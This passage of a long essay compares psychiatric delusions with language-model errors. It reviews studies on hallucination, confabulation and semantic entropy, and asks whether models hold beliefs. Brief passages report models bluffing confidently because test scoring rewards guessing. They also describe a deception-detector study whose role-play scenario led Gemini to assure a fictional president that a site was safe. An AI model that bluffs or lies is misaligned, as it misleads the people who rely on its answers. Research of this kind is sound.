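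The study is small and has no comparison group. The researchers had published their theory before the interviews and took some questions from an existing interview about disturbances in the sense of self, so they may have encouraged patients to describe their lives in these terms. They also had no independent record of what the patients did. Still, it is the first systematic study of double bookkeeping, and its main finding is hard to dismiss because patients have described the same thing unprompted. Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia, wrote that her life ran on two trains on parallel tracks, and that she struggled to keep them from colliding.

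The researchers also hold that double bookkeeping is specific to schizophrenia and closely related disorders. If so, it cannot explain DS's friendliness towards the "impostors", because his delusion followed a brain injury. His behaviour looks just like double bookkeeping from outside, but it may have a different cause.

### Why a patient might not act

The man with the ice cream may have believed that the CIA was there, and we can't tell from his stroll unless we also know what he wanted and what he feared. The simplest explanation is that he did not believe it. Currie would say that he only imagined it, and Schwitzgebel might say that he was in between believing and not believing.

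Bortolotti and Broome (2012), in *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions*, argue that patients often believe their delusions but fail to acquire or keep the motivation to act on them. They suggest three possible reasons. Patients may have avolition, a loss of the drive to start and carry through activities, which is common in schizophrenia. Their emotions may be disturbed. Their surroundings may also give a strange belief no support. For example, a man convinced he is a general has no troops, and nobody obeys his orders.

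Independent evidence supports the first two. Bleuler described patients who had lost the urge to do anything, and depression, which often accompanies schizophrenia, can make any effort seem pointless. Porcher also cites a 2007 study by Heerey and Gold, in which people with schizophrenia found things as pleasant and exciting as healthy people did, but their behaviour matched these feelings less closely. This suggests that the link between wanting something and acting on it can weaken even when the feeling is normal.

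Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, accepts that delusions are beliefs but finds this explanation incomplete. Lack of motivation may explain why a patient does nothing, but not why he does something that makes no sense if the delusion is true. The man who feared the CIA was motivated enough to leave the hospital and buy an ice cream.

Dutta's objection is fair against avolition, but less so against the other two reasons. A real pope might manure the fields if he lived in an asylum where nobody recognised him and the staff expected him to work. Flat emotion could explain why the man went out for ice cream, if he felt too little fear to outweigh a small pleasure. But then he should also be careless about real dangers, and a defender of the motivational explanation should be able to show that he was. If he looks both ways before crossing the road to the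 kiosk, he fears traffic but not the CIA, which looks much more like a lack of belief.

If emotion makes the difference between acting and not acting, people who act on delusions should also feel strongly about them. One recent finding suggests they do. *The specificity of the Threat/Control-Override concept in schizophrenia* covers 110 people who had committed homicide, 78 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. In that group, 69 per cent were highly emotionally involved in their delusion at the time. But everyone in the study had killed someone, so it doesn't show how many patients feel just as strongly and harm nobody. Violence is also an unusual way of acting on a delusion, as Wessely and colleagues found.

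Dutta proposes instead that patients hold two conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. An explicit belief is one that a person endorses and will defend in argument, and an implicit belief is one that she treats as true when she acts without reflecting. Dutta uses the compartments to describe what beliefs do and doesn't claim that they correspond to parts of the brain. Healthy people have them too. A zoo visitor may sincerely say that the tiger behind the glass cannot hurt him and still shrink back from it. The table applies the scheme to the patient who feared the CIA.

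| Where the delusion is | What he says | What he does without reflecting | Dutta's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compartments | Agents are waiting to kill him | Stays indoors | Delusion without double bookkeeping |
| Explicit only | Agents are waiting to kill him | Goes out for an ice cream | Double bookkeeping |
| Implicit only | There are no agents | Avoids going out | Early illness, or an ordinary irrational fear or prejudice |
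| Neither | There are no agents | Goes out for an ice cream | Recovery, or no delusion |

This has one advantage over the motivational explanation, which is that it makes sense of the man's actions, because he is acting on his belief that nobody is waiting for him. It also suggests a test. If double bookkeeping depends on acting without reflection, the man should hesitate when someone stops him at the door and reminds him of the agents. Dutta offers no evidence of this kind, and a patient who reflected and still went out unconcerned would be a problem for the whole scheme.

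Double bookkeeping probably isn't always unreflective, either. People with Capgras can live with a supposed impostor for a long time, sharing meals and making plans, and they must sometimes think about what they are doing. The scheme also fits other cases badly. The woman who said that her dead husband was also a patient in her hospital contradicted herself in speech, so both beliefs would have to be explicit. A looser idea from the philosopher David Lewis, whom Dutta cites, fits this case better. Lewis noticed that he had held three inconsistent beliefs about the directions of a street and a railway near his home, but had never brought all three to mind at once. The woman may likewise have called up one belief about her husband at a time.

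The most serious difficulty is where Dutta puts the delusion. Dutta says that delusions arise at least partly from emotional needs, that implicit beliefs are the most open to such influences, and that explicit beliefs respond better to evidence. We would therefore expect the delusion to be implicit and the sensible belief explicit. In double bookkeeping it is the other way round. The man defends the delusion in argument, where he ought to be most reasonable, and acts sensibly when he isn't thinking. Dutta allows beliefs to pass between the implicit and explicit compartments, but leaves how an implicit delusion becomes explicit for later work. Until that is answered, the scheme describes double bookkeeping more than it explains it.

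None of these explanations needs to cover every patient. A depressed man who cannot get out of bed to warn the police, a woman who thinks her voices come from another dimension, and DS chatting with the man he says isn't his father may fail to act for different reasons. The argument from action works only for patients who have ordinary motives, take the delusion to be about the shared world, and still don't act on it.

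### Whether words count for more than conduct

When philosophers say that a patient who doesn't act on a delusion is a poor example of a believer, they are often appealing to what we would ordinarily say about such a person. Rose and colleagues tested what people say in five online experiments with American participants. Most of the experiments used a story about Don, who suffers a brain injury and then tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

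In the first experiment, some of the 121 participants read that Don went on eating, living and sleeping with Katherine, and others read that he now refused to. In every group, between 90 and 100 per cent said yes when asked whether Don believed or thought that Katherine was an impostor. Don's behaviour made no significant difference to their answers.

The second experiment varied how often Don made his claim. He always treated Katherine as his wife, but he called her an impostor only once in one version and every day in the other. Participants rated their agreement from -3 to 3. They tended to deny that he believed his claim when he made it once (an average of -0.76), but agreed that he did when he made it daily (1.54). They also tended to agree that the Don who repeated his claim "thinks" that Katherine is his wife, though not that he "believes" it. In a third experiment, the same people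 attributed both thoughts to him. Many therefore took his conduct as a sign of a second, contradictory thought, which is close to Dutta's position.

The researchers also asked participants to choose between belief and imagining. Ninety per cent said that Don "at least on some level thinks" that Katherine is an impostor rather than that he is "just imagining" it. When the choice was between "actually believes" and "just imagines", only 63 per cent chose belief. More than a third chose imagining, in line with Currie's view, which fits poorly with the claim that people unambiguously see such delusions as beliefs.

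Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, repeated the first experiment with 5,788 people in 22 countries. When Don's conduct matched his words, 91 per cent said that he believed Katherine was an impostor, and 80 per cent still said so when it did not. The researchers suggest that people everywhere look first at what someone sincerely says and disregard conduct that conflicts with it. The fall of 11 percentage points shows that some people do take conduct into account, an effect the first study was probably too small to detect. The fall was 34 points in the sample from Guangzhou in China and 27 points in Mongolia, and Iranian participants were evenly divided when Don's conduct did not match his words.

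These results are good evidence about the everyday concept of belief. They count against philosophers who say that we stop ascribing beliefs when a person's words and conduct conflict. But they rest largely on one short story, in which Don never does anything to suggest he is insincere or confused, and the 2017 study gave people no way to answer "partly". Schwitzgebel could reasonably say that participants who had to choose yes or no picked the closer answer.

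The experiments also don't show what state a patient is in. If a belief is a state with certain causes and effects, the fact that most participants call a delusion a belief does not establish that it has them, just as a survey could not establish how the heart works. Rose and colleagues accept that scientists may have good reasons to set the everyday concept aside when they study how delusions arise. The influence of repetition on participants' judgments is a particular reason for caution, because saying something every day takes little effort for a person or a language model.

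The results should matter more to interpretationists, because ordinary people are experienced interpreters and they ascribed the belief to Don. But interpretationists also expect an ascribed belief to predict what someone does, and nobody asked the participants to predict anything. Suppose they had to predict whether Don would have dinner with Katherine the next evening. The belief that she is an impostor would suggest that he might not, but in the story he always does.

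## Which clinical word fits which model error

Researchers have borrowed psychiatric terms for the false statements of language models. Most call these statements hallucinations, some call them confabulations, and a few now call some of them delusions. Each term suggests a different explanation of the error, and research groups often use the same term for different errors. We therefore need to specify which false statements we mean before comparing them with a patient's.

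### How language models come to state falsehoods

A language model first learns from a huge body of text how passages tend to continue, and it answers a question by producing a probable continuation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this first stage of training would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Spelling follows learnable patterns but birthdays do not, so if someone's birthday is missing from the text, the model can only produce a plausible date. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text indicates how many are missing. If that share is 20 per cent, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

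Developers then train the model further, partly to make its answers more accurate. Kalai and colleagues think that falsehoods survive this stage because most tests used to score models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random earns a point about once in 365 tries and admitting ignorance never does, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally well-informed model that admits doubt. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

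Models differ widely in how much they bluff. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions the models had little or no basis for answering, such as questions about invented things or events after their training ended. Combined scores for holding back, avoiding flat falsehoods and stating a confidence that matched accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although the models were almost perfect at finding an answer in a document that contained it. This suggests that bluffing does not come only from a lack of ability, but the study did not test whether the way models are scored causes it.

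### The dispute over names

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a language model's false statements. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, criticises the word for now covering almost every kind of error. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object instead that a clinical hallucination is a sensory experience, and a language model has none. They prefer "confabulation" because a person who confabulates makes up details without recognising that they are wrong.

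Smith and colleagues also like the word "confabulation" because doctors often see it after damage to the right side of the brain, which leaves the left side to produce fluent, overconfident accounts. They compare a model to this unchecked left hemisphere, and a human reviewer to the missing right one. The comparison is a reasonable argument for human review, but it doesn't explain where a model's errors come from, because the model hasn't lost a part that used to check its output.

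De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. This happens more often when the recording is silent or unclear, much as people with hearing loss are more likely to hear voices. For chatbots they use "confabulation", comparing gaps in the training text to gaps in memory. Leading questions make false accounts more likely in both people and chatbots. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass if asked how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other, and a chatbot is more likely to give a false account if asked to explain why vaccines cause autism. De Boer and colleagues say that the behaviour is similar but the mechanisms are fundamentally different. If a model repeats a mistake from its training text, they call it misinformed instead.

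Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all these metaphors. They argue that a metaphor helps only if its source is clear, resembles the target closely enough and can be mapped onto it. In their view, "hallucination" meets none of these conditions. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, chatbots have no conscious perception, and hallucinations occur in perception, whereas chatbots make their mistakes in producing language. "Confabulation" also has competing definitions. If it is restricted to false memories, it applies only to someone who seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. They also reject other writers' proposal to use "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk indifferent to the truth.

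This standard is strict. Someone who says that a chatbot confabulates may mean only that it fills a gap with something plausible, and then the other differences do not matter. The objection is stronger against people who draw further conclusions from the word. Smith and colleagues list as an advantage of "confabulation" that it does not imply consciousness. But Pantsar and Fabry quote a definition from Bortolotti and Cox on which a person who confabulates believes the story. Anyone who uses the word in that sense for a model assumes that the model has beliefs.

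### What the comparison with illness leaves out

Most theories of delusion begin with a strange experience, such as the missing response when a man with Capgras delusion sees his wife. When a chatbot gives a false birthday, there is no such experience for the date to explain, and the program produces the date in the same way as the rest of its text.

Delusions also usually distress the people who have them and disrupt their lives. A model's falsehood can harm the person who relies on it, but we have no comparable evidence that it harms the model. In one study of the speech program Whisper, 38 per cent of the passages it invented contained violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content, which recalls the threatening voices that many patients hear. De Boer and colleagues attribute this content to patterns in the training text, not to fear.

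Doctors explain clinical confabulation by a fault, such as damage to memory or to the processes that check what a person recalls. Most theories of delusion also involve some such fault. A model can give a false birthday without one, because it produces false dates in the same way as true ones. Pantsar and Fabry think that a system that works by finding general patterns will make occasional mistakes. We should therefore explain a model's error by its training text and how developers scored the model, rather than by a broken part.

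### Sorting errors by asking again

A more useful approach is to sort the errors by how they behave. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published an influential method in *Nature*. They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely the meanings are spread. A simple version of this measure, called semantic entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If every answer means the same, H is 0, and if the answers split evenly between two meanings, it is 1. A high value warns that the model is probably producing what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. Their confabulations are wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar said in a news release from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch a model's consistent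 mistakes.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same word for errors that no rewording corrects, although Yarin Gal worked on both papers. They found that only 35 per cent of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

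Kim and colleagues propose a rule that does this. Take a question Q in its original wording, c₀, and a set V(Q) of other ways of asking it that add no hints. Let r(c) be the model's answer under condition c, where c is either c₀ or a member of V(Q). If r(c₀) is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

- **Recoverable error** (their "semantic illusion"): r(c) is correct for at least one c.
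- **Expressed uncertainty:** r(c) is correct for no c, and for at least one c the model expresses doubt.
- **Unrecovered error** (their "confabulation"): for every c, r(c) is wrong and expresses no doubt.

They applied the rule to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions with short answers. The alternatives for each question included thirty paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for how the program chooses among probable words. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels that agreed well with those from all thirty (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8). Across settings, the Llama model gave exactly the same text only 34 per cent of the time, but its labels agreed 85 per cent of the time.

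Adding paraphrases can turn an unrecovered error into a recoverable one but never the reverse. The proportion of unrecovered errors is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the right answer.

The rule is also lenient, because it counts an error as recoverable if the model gives even one right answer in thirty. For the typical recoverable question, the models were right on only 13 to 17 per cent of the paraphrases, and some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. A model guessing dates at random would give the right birthday at least once in thirty tries about 8 per cent of the time, and one guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would almost certainly be right at least once. The rule also counts a model as expressing uncertainty if it gives a confident falsehood 29 times and says "I don't know" once.

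When the researchers asked only for short answers, 36 per cent of the errors were unrecovered, 62 per cent were recoverable and 2 per cent were expressions of uncertainty. When they added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know", only 4 per cent were unrecovered and 32 per cent were expressions of uncertainty. Most errors that had survived every rewording were therefore replaced by an admission of uncertainty at least once. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, since many of the errors seem to have been guesses that the instructions had encouraged. A delusion, by contrast, would rarely change if a doctor told the patient that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

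Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that estimate the model's uncertainty gave, on average, their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model had already admitted doubt (0.61, against 0.54 for unrecovered errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones). With the "I don't know" instruction, they missed about half of the unrecovered errors that remained. The methods varied widely, so these averages are rough, but a detector can clearly look successful by flagging mostly answers that a reader would already distrust. Correction was harder than detection. The same seven methods corrected about 30 per cent of the recoverable errors they detected and less than 4 per cent of the unrecovered ones, while methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 per cent of the unrecovered errors.

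### Calling confident errors delusions

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose the word "delusion" because psychiatrists associate delusions with extraordinary conviction. They classify a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers on the same set of questions, and as an ordinary hallucination otherwise. If the correct answers have an average confidence of 0.80, a wrong answer at 0.85 is a delusion and one at 0.75 is a hallucination.

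The result depends heavily on how one measures confidence. The table gives the share of wrong answers that count as delusions for two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, on trivia questions. The smaller model got 39.8 per cent wrong and the larger one 24.7 per cent.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the words of its answer | 20.8% | 23.4% |
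| Agreement among repeated answers | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Confidence the model states along with its answer | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| Confidence the model states in a second step | 76.7% | 28.1% |

By the first three measures, delusions make up a larger share of the bigger model's errors than of the smaller model's, but by the last two they make up a far smaller share. The table therefore does not show whether larger models are more prone to delusions in this sense. The very high figures for the small model's stated confidence may come from the threshold. If a model gives about 95 per cent confidence whatever the question, and a few lower figures pull down the average for its right answers, most of its errors will lie above that average. When Xu and colleagues ranked the confidence scores instead of using the raw figures,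 the third measure fell from 48.6 to 19.2 per cent for the small model and from 71.9 to 35.7 per cent for the large one.

They did find other differences between the two groups of errors. When asked to reconsider, models kept their high-confidence errors more often than the others. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong also worked less well for high-confidence errors. But high-confidence errors were not especially resistant to evidence. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B twenty relevant passages with each question, high-confidence errors fell from 8.3 to 2.7 per cent of all answers and other errors from 31.6 to 9.7 per cent, a drop of a little over two thirds in each case. Psychiatrists define a delusion by its failure to change in the light of evidence, so this is a good reason not to call high-confidence errors delusions.

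Training experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation. They trained models on questions about fictional entities and mixed in false answers. High-confidence errors increased faster when the false answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. Some of these errors appeared even without any false answers in training, apparently because the model confused similar questions. Removing the most similar examples cut them from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of answers. A person who has heard the same mistake from many people, or who mixes up two similar names, may also be confidently wrong, but we would not call them deluded.

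### One question under three schemes

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model can give the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. They test the first by asking each question six times in a plain form. A model has the knowledge if it is right all six times and lacks it if it is wrong all six times, and they set aside the few questions in between. An error made with certainty is a "certainty misalignment" if the model has the knowledge and an "uninformed guess" if it does not. An uncertain error is "hesitation" if the model has the knowledge and "informed hedging" if it does not.

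They then took questions that three small models had answered correctly every time and changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful, some spelling mistakes or a hesitant manner. The models now got 3 to 14 per cent of these questions wrong. Between 9 and 43 per cent of these errors were made with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted their internal activity in a direction typical of correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors where the model had shown the knowledge, but only 5 to 7 per cent where it had not.

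One of their questions was "What is the national animal of Greenland?" Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "Polar bear" to the plain question, but "Arctic fox" when also told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Simhi and colleagues would call this an error despite knowledge. By Kim and colleagues' rule, it is a recoverable error if we treat the prompt with the instruction as the original, and not an error if we start from the plain one. Xu and colleagues consider only confidence, so they would call the answer a delusion if the model gave "Arctic fox" a probability of 0.8 and its right answers averaged 0.7, even though it answers the plain question correctly.

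The schemes differ even more for other patterns of answers. The table shows four invented patterns of ten answers to the same question. For simplicity, we assume that the answers are spread in the same way whether we reword the question or repeat it, and that an error counts as certain when more than 85 per cent of the answers agree with it.

| Ten answers | Kim and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues | Semantic entropy |
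|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic fox 7, polar bear 3 | Recoverable error | Ordinary hallucination | Probably set aside | 0.88 |
| Arctic fox 10 | Unrecovered error | Delusion | Uninformed guess | 0 |
| Arctic fox 4, musk ox 3, reindeer 3 | Unrecovered error | Ordinary hallucination | Informed hedging | 1.57 |
| Arctic fox 9, "I don't know" 1 | Expressed uncertainty | Delusion | Uninformed guess | 0.47 |

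In the second and third patterns the model is wrong every time, but it repeats one false answer in the second and has no settled answer in the third. Kim and colleagues call both "confabulation", and they note that such answers may vary in form while remaining wrong. Because their category includes errors that look like guesswork as well as errors that look like a fixed opinion, a high rate of unrecovered errors is not evidence that a model holds to particular falsehoods.

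The two uses of "confabulation" overlap only in the table's third pattern. Farquhar and colleagues would look for confabulations in the first and third patterns, where the answers vary, and Kim and colleagues find them in the second and third. De Boer and colleagues use the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" as an example of what leads a chatbot to confabulate. But Kim and colleagues use the same question to explain semantic illusions, which they contrast with confabulation, because people often answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah.

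"Confabulation" fits the third pattern best, since the model lacks the answer and fills the gap with something plausible. The first resembles a slip, in which a person says the wrong thing but could have said the right one. The second, a fixed false answer, looks most like a delusion because it stays the same when the question is reworded. But rewording gives the model no evidence against its answer. A woman who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken, not deluded, if she changes her mind when she sees an atlas. To show that a model's fixed false answer is more like a delusion than like her mistake, researchers would have to give the model good evidence against the answer and find that the answer did not change.

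## Whether a model's false statements express beliefs

If a woman tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia, you will normally assume that she believes it. It is less clear whether a language model believes that the Arctic fox is Greenland's national animal, even if it gives that answer however the question is phrased. The model may have no beliefs at all, or it may have beliefs that this answer doesn't express, just as a person can guess or misspeak. Only the second doubt arises for patients with delusions, but most views about models still closely resemble a view about delusions.

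### Models as believers

Interpretationism, which ascribes beliefs wherever they explain behaviour well, offers the most direct argument that models have them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, illustrate the theory with a man who buys a cup of coffee. We could in principle explain the purchase by describing his cells, but that explanation would be far more complicated, and not much more accurate, than saying that he wanted coffee and believed that buying some was the best way to get it. Interpretationists conclude that he has the belief and the desire. On this view, if the same kind of explanation works best for a chatbot, then the chatbot has beliefs too, whether or not it is conscious.

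Lederman and Mahowald reach this question through a puzzle about names. If a language model only passed on what people have written, as a library does, it could not give a new thing a new name and refer to it by that name. Yet models sometimes seem to do this. Interpretationists can explain it by saying that the model intends the name to refer to the thing.

Interpretationists need not treat every false statement as expressing a false belief. If a model answers "Arctic fox" however it is asked to name Greenland's national animal, ascribing that belief to it predicts its next answer, and perhaps also what it would put in a quiz about Greenland. If it names the fox, the musk ox and the reindeer in turn, no single belief predicts its answers, and they are better called guesses. Smolin and Wilder report in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) that ascribing beliefs to highly capable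 models predicts their behaviour well, but that ascribing them to early models does not.

The theory counts a chatbot's false statements as beliefs more readily than it does a patient's delusions, partly because a program that only produces text has few chances to act against what it has stated.

It is also hard to know what a chatbot wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we can often tell what an animal believes from what it does, because we know it wants food, safety or a mate. Researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, if any. A model that states a falsehood might believe it and want to inform the user, or disbelieve it and want to please the user. The umbrella example raised the same difficulty, but we at least know roughly what people want.

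Another worry is that interpretationism grants beliefs too easily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might ascribe beliefs to a thermometer, which is why some philosophers add further conditions. The paper still concludes that all viable interpretationist theories grant beliefs to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that models meet several leading theories' conditions for representing the world, but they find the evidence on whether models have stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

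Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend one of the broadest versions of the view that models have minds, though they take no position on consciousness. They consider several things that chatbots supposedly lack, such as a body, justification for their beliefs, and feelings of pleasure, and argue that none of these is necessary for belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more modest version and pay particular attention to errors. Critics often argue that a model that answers one question correctly and a slight variation wrongly never understood either. A tutor would suspect the same of a student who did well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's.

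Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make errors that resemble model hallucinations. In one memory experiment, participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "dream". Many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list, but psychologists do not conclude that these people have no real memories.

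Like Bortolotti's comparison of delusions with ordinary beliefs, this only removes an objection to ascribing beliefs. Bortolotti could point to what patients do as a positive reason to ascribe them, while Grzankowski and colleagues appeal to a thought experiment about a pen friend. They argue that if you had written to someone for years and found them coherent and interested in things, you would conclude that they had a mind without ever meeting them. It would then be arbitrary, they say, to change your view on learning that your friend was a machine.

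They treat this as a presumption that later evidence could overturn, and they apply it only to states such as belief and desire, not to conscious experience. But a language model learned to write by predicting the words of people who had beliefs, so we would expect its letters to read like a believer's whether or not it had beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues think that such explanations of a model's behaviour often assume what they are meant to prove. They may be right that learning by imitation does not show that a model lacks beliefs, but it does make the model's letters weaker evidence of belief than a stranger's.

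In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel also denies that an unfamiliar inner structure rules out belief. He imagines an alien that recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most of us to say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, however different its inner structure is from ours. If we used a separate word for the alien's state, we would need a third word for what it shares with ours, and we would use that third word most. But he also thinks that what a believer consciously feels is part of believing, so he does not call current models full believers.

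### Models as non-believers

One reason to deny that a model's false statements express beliefs is that the model may produce them without regard for the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without the attention to truth that a liar needs in order to hide it.

Even if they are right, models could still have beliefs. A salesman who will say anything to sell a car still has beliefs about the car, which he ignores while he talks. There is also some evidence that models are not wholly indifferent to truth. The models that Kim and colleagues tested often admitted uncertainty once they were allowed to say "I don't know", though saying it at random would also produce some of this effect.

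Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that models cannot even be bullshitters, because a bullshitter could choose to tell the truth, whereas a model has no notion of truth to disregard. To represent something as true, a system must represent a proposition (a claim that can be true or false), and Mácha thinks current models do not do this properly. He cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia, and the correction made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. He infers that the model does not store each fact separately, so changing one distorts others.

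But Mácha grants that models represent individual propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers in which a model encodes text). His objection is therefore to how models store propositions. The way they store them is a good explanation of why facts are hard to correct one at a time, but it is a weaker reason to deny that models have beliefs, because on dispositional and interpretationist theories it does not matter how a believer stores what it believes.

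Mácha also appeals to Davidson, who held that we can credit someone with beliefs only if we can interpret most of them as true. Mácha thinks models hallucinate too much to pass this test. David Chalmers, in work that Mácha criticises, argues that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many topics. Mácha answers that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs that they can justify, whereas a model produces true and false statements by the same process. The memory experiment counts against this contrast, because the associations that lead people to remember "sleep" also help them remember the words that really were on the list. The objection about falsity also depends on how often models are wrong. LU, who said that she was dead, still counted as a believer because she was right about most things, and the same defence could be made for a model that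 is right about most things.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* is closer to Berrios's view that delusions are empty speech. It argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Unlike Berrios's patients, chatbots can usually elaborate on their statements, so the argument has to rest on where the words come from. It therefore applies equally to a chatbot's true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France," and does not help us tell a hallucination from a correct answer.

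Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also thinks that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, but explains why we can still learn from them. When children pretend a doll is a baby, the doll is a prop in their game and does not have to intend anything. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is a prop in the same way, and that we pretend a character has said something to us. We can learn facts from such a game, just as we learn the answer to a sum by treating the marks on a calculator's screen as its reply to our question.

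This sounds like Currie's theory, on which patients imagine what they claim to believe, but Mallory thinks the user is pretending, not the program. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, his simple imitation of a therapist, and he took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. Philosophers apply the same test to delusions when they ask whether a supposed belief affects the rest of what a person thinks and does. Mallory allows that some users really are deluded about chatbots.

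Other writers think the model is the one pretending. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, favours an account on which a model simulates whatever text is plausible in its situation, which usually means working out what a helpful assistant would say. If a user tells it to play a villain, the views it expresses can reverse at once. This might explain a hallucinated birthday. A well-informed assistant would know the date, so a model playing one supplies a date as part of the performance.

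Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found that models drop some roles more easily than others. One test, designed to provoke lies, cast a model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a secure site is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In scenarios like this one, telling the model that it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself almost always brought it back to its usual identity. But when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it went on claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, though convincing evidence could change its answer. Instructing Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

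The researchers conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Currie could say that the model was imagining that it was Qwen and no longer realized it was imagining. But as Levy argued about patients, someone who mistakes an imagining for a belief tends to end up believing it, and it is hard to see how the two would differ here. Either way, the state is not much like a delusion. Gemini had a reason to think it was Qwen, because it had been told so, and it dropped the idea when given good evidence against it.

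### Quasi-beliefs and in-between beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. As Congdon reports, he does this because most philosophers think belief requires more than being interpretable in this way. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner that has a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment.

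On this account, a fixed false answer can be a false quasi-belief, and researchers can study it without first agreeing on a theory of belief. Congdon objects that the term also covers programs as simple as ELIZA, so it does not describe what is distinctive about current models. He also doubts that the notion is useful if one instruction can reverse a quasi-belief. This second objection is more serious for a comparison with delusions, which stand out because almost nothing changes them. A statement that disappears when a user asks the model to play a villain changes too easily to resemble a delusion. But Chalmers can allow that some quasi-beliefs are far more stable than others, and a study of model error could concentrate on the stable ones.

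Schwitzgebel introduces a similar term, "belief*", for a state that resembles belief in behaviour, whether or not it involves consciousness. He says that to believe* something, a model should consistently say so when asked, rarely deny it or claim not to know, often rely on it when it is relevant to other questions, and draw the obvious conclusions when they matter. Its answers should also be fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

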